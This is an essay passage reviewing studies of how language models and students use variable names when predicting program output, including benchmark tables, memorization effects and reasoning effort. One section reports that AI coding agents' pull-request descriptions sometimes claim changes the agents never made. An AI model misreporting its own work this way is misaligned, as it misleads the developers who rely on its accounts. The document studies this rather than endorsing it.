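With misleading names, students who answered correctly usually took longer than those who answered incorrectly. In most of the other versions, faster answers were more often right. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue because they have to suppress the word. A student may likewise have to suppress the meaning of a false name before tracing the code. The result fits that explanation, but the students chose their own pace, and those who worked slowly may also have been more careful or more skilled. The experiment therefore doesn't show that extra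 time would have helped the others answer correctly. Students who took a very long time mostly answered incorrectly.

Two details of the design limit what the small drop in accuracy can show. The function's own name was `myFunct` even in the version with original names, so that version lacked what is often the most informative name. The misleading names came at random from other programs on a common theme. A function originally called `fibfib`, which computes a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, became `smoothArea`, and its input `n` became `_lastNSecs`. Such names are distracting, but they don't suggest a particular wrong answer as `count_evens` does. Names that did might mislead people more.

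### The same tasks for seven models

In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, three of the same researchers (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) then gave these tasks to seven language models. None had more than about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), so they were much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Four had been trained to reason, which means that they write out intermediate steps before answering. The other three were built to follow instructions or to write code.

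Each model answered every question 25 times under varied instructions. Some instructions were to simulate the program line by line, while others limited the answer's length or added distracting code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with students grouped by the experience they reported.

| Reader | Original variable names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
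| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate students | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
| "Expert" students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B (reasoning) | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-mini (reasoning) | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instructions) | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B (code) | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
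| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (code) | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

Only the DeepSeek reasoning model and SmolLM3 did well enough for their results to be informative. If a model gets only 5% right with the original names, its score can't fall much when the names change, so a steady score doesn't show that the model is robust.

Both of the stronger models did about as well with neutral names as with the original ones, so they evidently didn't need the original variable names to trace these functions. But misleading names lowered their scores by 11 to 12 points, much as some professionals in the 2017 experiment did worse with the original names than with letters. The DeepSeek model's score fell from 58% to 38% in JavaScript, but only from 70% to 65% in Python. Each of its scores in the table summarizes 500 answers, but these come from just 20 functions, so the size of the drop might be quite different on another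 set.

The pooled scores also understate what the two models can do, because their accuracy fell sharply when the instructions left them little room to write out steps. But more careful instructions didn't clearly protect them from misleading names. When told to simulate the code line by line and given a worked example, the DeepSeek model correctly predicted 13 of the 20 outputs with original names, 14 with neutral names and 9 with misleading ones, though 20 outputs are too few to settle the matter.

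Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also measured how much reasoning the models wrote, using a second set of 50 functions. Nine models, partly different from the first seven, averaged 911 tokens per correct answer with original names, 925 with neutral names and 962 with misleading names. The increase from original to misleading names was about 6%, whereas the students' time had risen by about 40%. Tokens and seconds aren't directly comparable, and the functions were different, but these figures don't suggest that the models detected the misleading names and reasoned at much greater length, as the students seem to have done.

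The researchers also checked whether misleading names made the models more confident in their wrong answers, measuring confidence by the probabilities the models gave to the words they wrote. Average confidence was lower with misleading names than with neutral ones on 26 tasks and higher on 24, so there was no general shift towards confident mistakes.

In the table, the "expert" students are the only human group to do better with misleading names than with the original ones. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that experts rely less on names and more on code structure, and note that no model shows the same rise. But these experts were undergraduates who reported more than a year of experience, and they gave only 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with the misleading ones. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of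 39, so the rise may not be real. It also seems to conflict with the results of Schankin and colleagues, in which experienced programmers gained the most from descriptive names. Both findings could be true if experienced readers use good names well and also recover quickly from bad ones, but no experiment here tested the same people in both situations.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also compared which tasks were hard for models and for people. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order of difficulty is the same for both and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation with the students was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models. For the other three models it was between 0.02 and 0.10, too low to distinguish from chance. Phi-4-mini had the highest correlation but got only about 5% of the answers right, so a model's order of difficulty can resemble people's even when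 the model fails nearly all the tasks.

The correlation doesn't show that names cause the shared difficulty. It covers all five versions of the functions, including those with rearranged steps, and some tasks are laborious under any names. One task asked for the result of `myFunct(14)`, where the function repeatedly adds up its own earlier results until it reaches 927. One of the twelve students who saw it with original or misleading names got it right. Tracing those steps is hard for a person or a model, whatever the variables are called.

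## The case that relying on names is rational

Programmers who understand code well still rely on its names, arguably with good reason. Names usually match what the code does, and working out its behaviour without them is slow and error-prone. A reader who ignored names would be discarding reliable evidence, and so would do worse than one who used them. If this argument is right, a language model that loses accuracy when the names change may have been making good use of them before.

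How much weight a reader should give a name depends on how reliable the name is and how well the reader can follow the code without it. A small calculation with invented figures makes this precise.

### When the name and the code disagree

Suppose a reader finds a function called `count_evens` and knows that it counts either odd numbers or even numbers. Before seeing the name or the body, the reader thinks the two equally likely. Names in this kind of code are right 95% of the time. The reader skims the body and concludes that the function counts odd numbers, and such quick readings are right 90% of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a wrong name doesn't make a misreading more likely.

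A clash like this can arise in two ways. If the function counts odd numbers, the name is wrong and the reading is right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. If it counts even numbers, the name is right and the reading is wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. The reading therefore has about a 32% chance of being right, so the reader should believe the name.

Now suppose the reader works through the body carefully, and careful readings are right 99.9% of the time. The two products become 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.04995 and 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095. The reading now has a 98% chance of being right, so the reader should conclude that the name is wrong.

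The name is equally reliable in both cases, but it cuts the quick reader's confidence from 90% to 32% and the careful reader's only from 99.9% to 98%. The reader's own reading outweighs the name once it is more accurate than the name, which here means above 95%. A name therefore deserves less influence as the reader's own reading improves. Someone who checks every remainder in `count_evens` and still answers that it counts even numbers is overweighting the name, which means giving it more influence than its reliability and the other evidence justify.

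The same figures show that ignoring names makes a quick reader less accurate. Over many such functions, a quick reader who ignores the names is right 90% of the time, while one who sides with the name whenever it disagrees with the quick reading is right 95% of the time. The two disagree on 14% of the functions, and a reader who studies only those carefully is right about 99.5% of the time. Studying every function carefully would raise this to 99.9%, but would take about seven times as many careful readings.

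This strategy depends on the errors being independent, and for people they often aren't. The misleading names in `replaceChars` led developers in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment to misread the code. Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol (2015), in *Linguistic antipatterns*, connect such mistakes to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first interpretation. If a wrong name makes a quick reader misread the body half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the share of functions where a wrong name goes unnoticed rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, because the reader more often sees no conflict between the name and the body that would prompt a careful reading.

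### The cost of reading without names

Reading code takes people a lot of time. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that developers spend 58% of their time understanding code. People also make mistakes when reading it. The students tested by Nguyen and colleagues got most outputs wrong, even for short functions.

The argument gets weaker as it becomes easier to work out what the code does. A reader who can run the program learns its output from a single run, and the name then matters only for questions about intent. A model with room to write out every step is in a similar position if it traces the steps accurately.

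### How often names are wrong

Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol collected 17 kinds of mismatch between names, comments and code, which they call linguistic antipatterns. One is a method whose name begins with "get" but which returns nothing. They wrote a tool to look for these mismatches and ran it on Java and C++ projects containing 129,984 methods. It gave 3,909 warnings about methods, or 3% of the methods if no method triggered two. In an earlier check, 72% of the tool's warnings were correct, so the real rate of these mismatches may be nearer 2%.

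Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Linguistic Antipatterns Affecting APIs*, ran the same tool on 2.4 million methods from 75 popular Java libraries, counting every release separately, and it flagged 1.8% of them. Given these figures, the assumption that 95% of names are right looks conservative.

But the tool mostly compares a method's name with its return type and the words in its comment. It would not flag `count_evens`, because the function returns a number, as its name implies. Misleading names of this kind are hard to count because someone has to understand each function first. The two harmful cases among Avidan and Feitelson's six library methods are too few for an estimate, but they suggest that the tool misses many misleading names.

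The tool also flags harmless names. The Java framework Spring has a method called `isTrue`, which sounds as if it returns true or false. It returns nothing and, as documented, stops with an error if a condition is false. Aghajani and colleagues found that programmers had 29% higher odds of introducing a bug when they began using a flagged method than when they began using an unflagged one. When the researchers read the code changes behind the three kinds of mismatch that accounted for most of this difference, they found no strong evidence that the mismatches had caused the bugs.

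An average also hides large differences between kinds of names. In the data from Arnaoudova and colleagues, only 0.5% of the methods whose names imply a result return nothing. Among methods whose names begin with "is", 7% return something other than true or false with no explanation. Among methods whose names imply a collection of items, 23% return a single item or nothing. Of the stored values with plural names, 70% hold only one thing, such as a setting called `_stats` that is either true or false. A reader who trusted all these names equally would trust some too much and others too little.

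Some of these mismatches do mislead people. The researchers showed 30 programmers a method called `isValid` that returns a number with three possible values. Three of the programmers assumed that it could return only two.

Even an accurate name may not tell a reader exactly what a function does. In *How Developers Choose Names* (2021), Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues asked students and professionals what `add([1,2,3], [4,5,6])` would return. About 71% expected the numbers to be added in pairs, giving [5,7,9], and 21% expected one list of six numbers. The name `add` would be accurate for either function. In the same survey, people agreed that `pay(hours, rate)` concerned paying someone for work, but 49 thought it calculated the amount and 36 thought it transferred the money. Such names are good evidence of a function's general purpose but much weaker evidence of its exact output.

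### Why comments need more caution

A comment can explain a calculation, state a unit or warn about a special case, so it usually gives the reader more information than a name. It can also be wrong in more ways. If a comment makes ten independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being right, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is wrong. This may partly explain why *DocPrism* estimated that at least 11% of code-documentation pairs contain errors, far more than the share of names that the tools flag.

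If comments are right 89% of the time and a quick reading of the code is right 90% of the time, the reading has only a 53% chance of being right when the two disagree, so the sensible response is to read the code again. The 89% figure may understate how reliable comments are, though, because a comment with one wrong detail can still be right about the point in question.

Programmers can change code without updating its comments. Wen and colleagues examined the full history of 1,500 Java projects and found that only 13% to 20% of code changes came with a change to the related comments. Most small changes leave a comment as true as before, so this figure doesn't measure how often comments are wrong, but it does show how often they could become outdated.

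In one of these projects, Alluxio, a developer renamed `mIn` to `mStream` throughout the code but missed a comment that mentioned the old name. The program ran normally, and the comment stayed wrong until somebody corrected it 20 days later. In another, bitcoinj, a misspelled setting had prevented a time limit from working. A developer corrected the spelling in the code but not in an example in a comment, so anyone who copied the example would have reintroduced the bug.

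Names go out of date too. When Arnaoudova and colleagues asked developers what had caused the mismatches in their own projects, the most common answer, given eight times, was that the code had changed after the name was chosen. Developers also said that the name was a deliberate choice (seven times), or attributed the mismatch to a lack of thought (five) or reused code (two). When a programmer renames something, a missed occurrence of the name usually causes an error, but a missed comment doesn't.

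A comment and a name can also contradict each other, and a reader then has to check the code to see which is right. The development environment Eclipse contains a method called `isNavigateForwardEnabled`, with a comment about "a back navigation". The body checks whether the user can go forward, so the name is right and the comment is wrong. The tool flagged contradictions between a comment and a method's name or other declared details in 2.5% of the methods that had comments.

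Readers often turn to comments when something has gone wrong, which may be when comments are least reliable. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) found that changes that left comments inconsistent with the code were about 1.5 times as likely to introduce a bug as other changes. Hurried work could explain both the bug and the neglected comment. Either way, a programmer hunting for a bug should trust nearby comments less than the average comment.

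### Text written by AI agents

These rates describe code that people wrote, but AI agents now write much of the code that programmers and models read. *Context Matters* (2026), a study of generated docstrings, warns that such docstrings can be plausible but wrong about parameters, side effects or errors, and recommends that developers treat them as drafts. The study doesn't measure how often these mistakes occur.

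*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 pull requests, or proposed sets of changes to a project, by AI agents and found that 63% changed code without changing any documentation file. Among accepted requests that only reorganized code, the figure was about 78%, but such changes often need no new documentation. The study had no comparison with human programmers and didn't count comments inside code files. Its results show that agents often leave documentation files unchanged, but give little indication of how many of those files became wrong.

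Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, came closer to measuring errors. They scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests matched the code changes, checking, for example, whether an agent that mentioned tests had changed any test files. By this score, about 1.7% of the descriptions clearly did not match. The true rate could be higher, because the score missed almost half of the clear mismatches in a sample that the researchers checked by hand. Among 432 descriptions that they found to be partly or wholly wrong, the most common fault was claiming changes that the agent had not made.

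The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, so how much a reader should trust a text can depend on who wrote it. However, these descriptions were new when the agents submitted them, while comments can go out of date over the years.

### When the usual habit fails

The main objection to the argument is that relying on names works for ordinary code but fails on unusual code. Some programs have had their names stripped out. Programmers sometimes copy code and forget to adapt its names. Someone may also choose names to deceive, and readers who usually trust names are easier to fool.

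Trusting unreliable names can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose that in some collection of programs a name is as likely to be wrong as right. A quick reader who sides with the name whenever it conflicts with their own reading of the code will be right half the time, but could be right 90% of the time by ignoring the names. False names can also mislead a reader who trusts them, in which case the reader's answers should shift towards what the names suggest. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tests for this shift separately from a general loss of accuracy.

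Defenders of names can reply that a rational reader doesn't trust every name equally. Such a reader knows that `var1` carries no information, and takes one wrong name in a file as a reason to doubt the others. Suppose half the names are wrong in one file in every twenty, and 3% are wrong in the rest. About 95% of all names are then right. But if a reader checks one name in a file and finds it wrong, the chance that the next is right is only 75%. If that one is wrong too, the chance for a third falls to 53%.

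This reply works only if the reader can tell when a name is wrong. Strangeness alone is a poor guide, because programmers' choices vary so much that a name the reader would never have chosen is usually fine. When Feitelson and colleagues asked people to name the same things, the median chance that two of them chose the same name was 6.9%. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024) also found a low chance of agreement when they showed people actual code with the original variable names removed.

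Checking text against code is hard for language models as well. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a project in which three AI agents edited the code every day. The researchers listed 47 documentation statements that had gone out of date and 20 errors they had planted. A single pass by a language model found only about half of the outdated documentation. This was one project, and the model checked documentation rather than names, but a reader that misses half of the errors can't adjust its trust in the text very well.

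The reply also means that, when the question is what a short program does, the argument justifies relying on names only for a model that can read the code too. To judge whether to trust the name `count_evens`, a reader must be able to work out that the code counts odd numbers. A model that follows names because it can't follow code will give many of the same answers on ordinary programs, but it can't adjust its trust in this way.

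When a test shows a model one short function at a time, the model can't tell how reliable the surrounding names are. It therefore has reason to start by assuming that a name is as reliable as names in ordinary code. It can also read the whole function, which is the best evidence of whether this name is an exception.

### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

Machine-learning researchers had a similar dispute about images and ordinary text. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. A system might recognize cows partly by the grass they usually stand on, for example, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. By this definition, relying on names is a shortcut if changing the names in a program is a fair way to make the test harder. The two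 sides disagree about whether it is, so calling the reliance a shortcut doesn't settle whether it is a flaw.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers rely on patterns that do help them predict what a picture shows, but that tiny changes to the picture can reverse. Training a system only for accuracy does not discourage it from using such patterns. Names are similar, because they are useful in ordinary programs but anyone can change them without changing what the program does. The comparison is limited, because people can barely see the patterns in the images, whereas programmers choose names for readers to use.

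Critics often call a correlation "spurious" when a model shouldn't rely on it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates two ideas behind that word. A feature is informative if it helps predict the answer. The answer is invariant to the feature if changing the feature wouldn't change the answer. Both can be true at once, and almost any feature of a text correlates with the answer to some degree, so researchers need to know the subject to decide which correlations are a threat.

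For code, part of that knowledge is the exact rule that consistent renaming doesn't change the right answer in output prediction. A name can still be good evidence of something that renaming wouldn't change. Renaming `count_odds` today wouldn't change what its programmer wanted when writing it, yet the name is some of the best evidence of what that was, because the programmer's intent led to both the name and the code. Similarly, low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings rain, so it is sensible to read the barometer even though moving its needle by hand wouldn't change the weather. In output prediction, however, the reader also has the code, which determines the answer.

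*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied how names can both mislead and help models that predate today's large language models. One task was to suggest a function's name from its code. A model correctly suggested "sort" for a function that sorted a list called `arr`, a common abbreviation for "array". When the researchers renamed the list `f`, the model suggested "open". Their explanation is that `f` often stands for a file, and many functions that use it in the training data are called "open". But replacing every name with a placeholder also made the suggestions worse, lowering a standard accuracy score by 13% for Java and 30% for Python.

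The researchers then tried to remove only the harmful part of the models' reliance on names. They trained each model to make predictions from the names alone, from the code without its names, and from the two together. They then subtracted from each final prediction the part that came from the names alone. The names could still help in combination with the code, but `f` could no longer make "open" more likely without support from the rest of the function.

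Removing the direct reliance on names from CodeBERT, an early language model for code, raised its score for naming functions by 37.9% on programs whose identifiers the researchers had replaced with random ones from other programs. On the original programs, the score rose by 0.5%. If relying directly on names had been the best policy for ordinary code, the score on those original programs should have fallen. The small rise suggests that CodeBERT had been overweighting names even where they were normal, although its extra training on code without names may also have helped.

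## The case that relying on names shows weak understanding

Critics can accept that names are good evidence of what a program is for. Their main argument concerns output prediction, where the code already determines the answer. It has five steps:

1. The code and the input together determine the output.
2. A reader who understands the code can work out the output from them.
3. Consistent renaming doesn't change what the program does, so this reader can still work out the output afterwards.
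4. Language models give more wrong answers after renaming.
5. The models therefore don't understand the code, or understand it less well than their original scores suggest.

The first step is true of any self-contained, deterministic program, and the third follows from the definition of consistent renaming. The dispute is about the second step, which assumes that understanding guarantees a right answer, and about how much renaming affects models.

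### Swapping Python's built-in functions

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023). They argue that a reader who properly understands a programming language knows which changes don't affect a program's behaviour, whereas a system that relies on correlations between words has learned only a shortcut.

Their test relied on Python letting programmers reassign the names of built-in functions. Normally, `len` returns the length of a value and `print` displays a value. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names, so a programmer must write `len(print(x))` to display the length of `x`.

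The researchers took 1,000 functions from public Python projects and added a line before each that swapped the names of two built-in functions. They then compared the probabilities that models assigned to two completions of each function, the original code, which the swap had made wrong, and a version that used the swapped names correctly. Every model they tested, including several versions of GPT-3, gave the wrong code the higher probability every time. In some model families, this preference was stronger in the larger models.

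Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, less than 4%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the models were evidently following the usual meanings of the names. The researchers conclude that the models did not deeply understand code and that making them larger would not be enough to change this.

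The comparison of probabilities is weak evidence for this, because it measures what programmers usually write, and they hardly ever swap `len` and `print`. The chat models' answers are better evidence, since those models were asked directly for the correct program. But the swap differs from the renaming in the five-step argument, because that renaming leaves familiar symbols with their familiar meanings. With the swap, the models had to override the meanings these names have in almost every Python program. Their failure shows that they did not apply an unusual rule they had been given, but they might still have been able to follow `len` in an ordinary program.

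In a later study, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers explicitly gave 11 leading models the rules of a small language similar to C and asked for the final values of a program's variables. Under the ordinary rules, the best accuracy was about 90%. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules changed, for example by making `+` mean subtraction, or when the programs became more complex. The researchers had replaced descriptive variable names in the human-written programs with random strings, so descriptive names can't explain the models' successes on those programs.

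In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave open-source models an easier task, predicting whether a program would finish normally or stop with an error such as a division by zero. The models still did especially badly when familiar symbols exchanged meanings. They also did badly when new symbols replaced the familiar ones, even though a new symbol has no old meaning to override, so unfamiliar notation may be part of the problem. People who understand arithmetic would also make mistakes if every plus sign meant subtraction.

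### Summaries without names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues tested consistent renaming on four models (GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) using two collections of Python programs. ClassEval contains classes with descriptive names, such as `MinesweeperGame`, and its variable names have a median length of about eight characters. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contests. Its variable names have a median length of about two characters, and names like `n` and `s` are common.

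Renaming made summaries of the ClassEval programs much worse. GPT-4o's score for describing whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and the other models lost between 11 and 20 points. On the contest programs, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1, and the average loss across the four models was about 3 points. GPT-4o recognized the game when the Minesweeper class had its original names, but after renaming it described line by line how the code updates a grid.

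We would expect most of this from any reader who loses evidence about a program's purpose. The contest programs had little such evidence to begin with. The scoring also favoured summaries that stated the purpose. The grader compared each summary with a reference, so an accurate description of grid updates could get a low mark.

But lost information doesn't explain everything. All four models lost the same names, yet the scores for GPT-4o's class summaries fell by 29 points and DeepSeek V3's by only 11. DeepSeek V3 evidently recovered more of the code's purpose from what remained. The comparison depends on GPT-4o's grading, though a bias towards its own summaries would not obviously explain why their scores fell the most.

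### Outputs without names

The fall in output prediction is more surprising, because the names add no information about the answer. For this test, Le and colleagues kept only programs with many possible paths through the code, which left 37 classes and 96 contest solutions. Each model answered every question five times. The researchers tried four kinds of new names:

- neutral names, such as `var1`
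- look-alike names, made of long strings of similar characters
- terms from unrelated fields, such as medicine
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Programs and model | Original | Neutral | Look-alike | Unrelated | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes: GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
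| Classes: Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| Classes: DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Classes: Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| Contests: GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Contests: Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| Contests: DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Contests: Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

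Accuracy fell in 31 of the 32 comparisons with the original names. The paper's abstract reports "consistent reductions" on tasks of this kind, but its conclusion describes performance on them as "largely invariant except where names are semantically active". The table fits the abstract better, although five of the drops are smaller than one point.

Individual figures are uncertain because the collections are small. Each class counts for 2.7 points, so GPT-4o's drop from 76.6 to 70.2 on the classes is a difference of two or three classes. The 32 comparisons are also far from independent, because they share the same programs and only eight original scores. Still, the average score after renaming is below the original in every row, and chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

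On the contest programs, misleading names did the least harm, lowering scores by 3 points on average, compared with 14 for look-alike names. If the models' main weakness were treating names as accurate, misleading names should have done the most harm. GPT-4o scored 82.3 with misleading names, almost the same as with the original ones, but only 68.7 with look-alike names. On the classes, look-alike names also lowered scores the most, by 9 points on average, compared with 4 for misleading names, although misleading names were the worst kind for Qwen3-Coder.

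Look-alike names make variables hard to tell apart, even though they don't mislead the reader about what the variables hold. With such names, the second line of `count_odds` might read `return sum(l1l1 % 2 for l1l1 in l11l)`. Language models process tokens rather than letter shapes, but these strings probably split into very similar tokens, which are easy to confuse. A model could therefore read the wrong variable at some step even if it understands exactly how the program works.

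### Remembered outputs

Neutral names also lowered accuracy, by an average of 7 points on the contest programs and 4 on the classes, and tracking doesn't obviously explain why. Le and colleagues suspected that some of these programs and their outputs were in the models' training data, and that the original names helped the models reproduce memorized outputs. To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs whose correct outputs differed from the old ones, then counted how often a model gave the old output for a new input. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a match could easily be a coincidence.

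GPT-4o gave an old output 13 times on the contest programs with their original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. These counts are small, but they support the idea that familiar names can trigger a memorized answer. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output for a contest program, yet look-alike names lowered its accuracy on these programs from 99.3% to 91.8%, so memorization of this kind can't account for every drop.

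Where a model does remember answers, a drop after renaming has a different meaning. Suppose it remembers a share *r* of the published answers and works out the others with accuracy *a*. If renaming prevents it from remembering but doesn't affect how well it reads code, its scores are

original score = r + (1 − r) × a

score after renaming = a

If *a* is 75% and *r* is 50%, the original score is 87.5%, and renaming lowers it by 12.5 points. The model's ability to read code is the same in both tests.

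As the critics suspected, memorization inflated the original score, which exaggerated how well the model reads programs. But the drop measures how much the model had memorized, which weakens their case, and the best evidence of its understanding is the 75% it still gets right.

### Why GPT-5.2's score fell

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a public collection of short Python functions. They replaced the identifiers with names taken at random from 50 popular Python projects, choosing common names more often, so the new names were ordinary but usually unrelated to the function. A newer model's score fell by more than 20 points.

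All 14 models did worse after renaming, but most only slightly. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.2% to 75.8%, while the other 13 lost 2.8 points on average. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99.2% to 98.4%, a difference small enough to be chance.

GPT-5.2's result seems to be weaker evidence of a heavy dependence on names when compared with the results of the researchers' other changes. In one test, they rearranged the code without changing its behaviour, for instance by turning `for` loops into `while` loops. In another, they kept each program as it was and wrote ten new inputs for it. They also kept the original programs and inputs but reworded the prompt, instructing the models to track types and report any error the program would cause, with an example of such an error.

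| What changed | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.2 | 97.2 | 99.2 |
| Names | 75.8 | 93.9 | 98.4 |
| Arrangement of the code | 76.4 | 87.9 | 95.8 |
| Inputs | 79.6 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Wording of the prompt | 76.2 | 97.1 | 99.4 |

The last two rows cover only the 684 programs for which the researchers had ten new inputs. The original scores on these programs were almost the same.

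GPT-5.2 did about equally badly after every change, including the three that kept the original names. With the reworded prompt, it scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones, so the original inputs no longer gave it any advantage. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 had memorized many of the benchmark's questions and answers, and that almost any change made it work out the answers instead.

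GPT-5.2 could have seen the answers in training, since CRUXEval appeared in 2024 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page gives the model's knowledge cutoff as the end of August 2025. According to the formula above, it would have had to have memorized about 97% of the answers to score 99.2% before renaming and 75.8% after it. That is a large share, but the answers are short, which makes memorization more plausible.

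Spiess and colleagues did not test directly for memorization. In about 4% of the cases GPT-5.2 had previously got right, the reworded prompt also led it to predict errors that wouldn't occur. The researchers could not explain the rest of its new mistakes.

### A model that answered without reasoning

The comparison between the models was also uneven. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default settings because developers often do. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model's default reasoning effort is "none", so it answers without first writing any reasoning. The prompt also told the models to output only the answer, so GPT-5.2 could not write out a step-by-step trace of a program.

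The other two models could reason before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* lists GPT-5 Nano's default reasoning effort as "medium", and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists Gemini 3's as "high". Reasoning probably explains why GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, beat GPT-5.2 by 17 points on new inputs. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5, and that compression made it less likely to overfit.

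Models predict program output much more accurately when they reason first. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested newer models on 371 longer Python and C++ programs, asking for final outputs and the values of variables partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with high reasoning effort and 25.2% at its lowest setting. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 63.8% with high effort and 8.6% with reasoning off.

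GPT-5.2 scored 75.8% after renaming, which is therefore roughly what it can do when it has to answer immediately. That score is weak evidence of how it would handle renamed code if it could reason first. The two models that did reason lost 3.3 and 0.9 points.

### Getting every input right

Spiess and colleagues argue that a model which truly understands a program should predict its output for every input. They propose a measure called program-level strict robustness:

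PSR = (1/|P|) × Σₚ Πᵢ c(p, i)

Here *P* is the set of programs, and *c*(*p*, *i*) is 1 if the model's answer for program *p* on input *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong. The product is 1 only if every answer for a program is right, so PSR is the share of programs on which the model makes no mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 Nano 82.8% and GPT-5.2 56.1%.

A model can't get a high PSR by remembering the answer to one published question, which is an advantage of the measure. But PSR counts a single careless mistake the same as a complete failure to follow the program. A reader who understands every program but makes mistakes in 3% of calculations would get all ten inputs right for only 74% of programs.

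GPT-5.2's score is also better than it looks. If its mistakes on the new inputs had been spread at random, its accuracy of 79.6% would have led it to predict every input correctly for only about 10% of the programs. It did so for 56%, even with reasoning off, which means that its mistakes were concentrated in certain programs. A model can evidently understand some programs well and others badly, and a single verdict on whether it "understands code" would hide that difference.

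### Mistakes by a reader who understands

The second step of the critics' argument is plainly false if it means that a reader who understands code never makes mistakes. The students Nguyen and colleagues tested got most outputs wrong even with the original names, and few people would conclude that those students understood nothing about programs.

Critics can make the weaker claim that a reader who understands code may make mistakes, but renaming shouldn't make them more frequent. This is more reasonable, but it overlooks how names help a reader follow a calculation. Someone who knows how to multiply large numbers will make more mistakes if the digits are hard to read. Similarly, descriptive names can help even a reader who traces every step remember which variable holds the running total.

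In a long calculation, a small increase in mistakes per step can cause a large drop in the accuracy of the final answer. Suppose a program takes 100 steps and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. A reader who gets each step right 99.9% of the time will get the final answer right about 90% of the time. If harder names lower the accuracy per step to 99.7%, the final answer will be right only about 74% of the time, even though the reader still follows the same correct procedure.

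Models also make more mistakes on longer calculations even when the names stay the same. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, each program had one input that led to a shorter run and one that led to a longer run. GPT-5.6 Sol, with high reasoning effort, predicted 93.0% of the outputs correctly for the shorter runs and 77.0% for the longer ones. In one contest program, a loop ran 5 times on the shorter input and 1,002 times on the longer one. A model that predicts only the first output correctly may well understand the loop.

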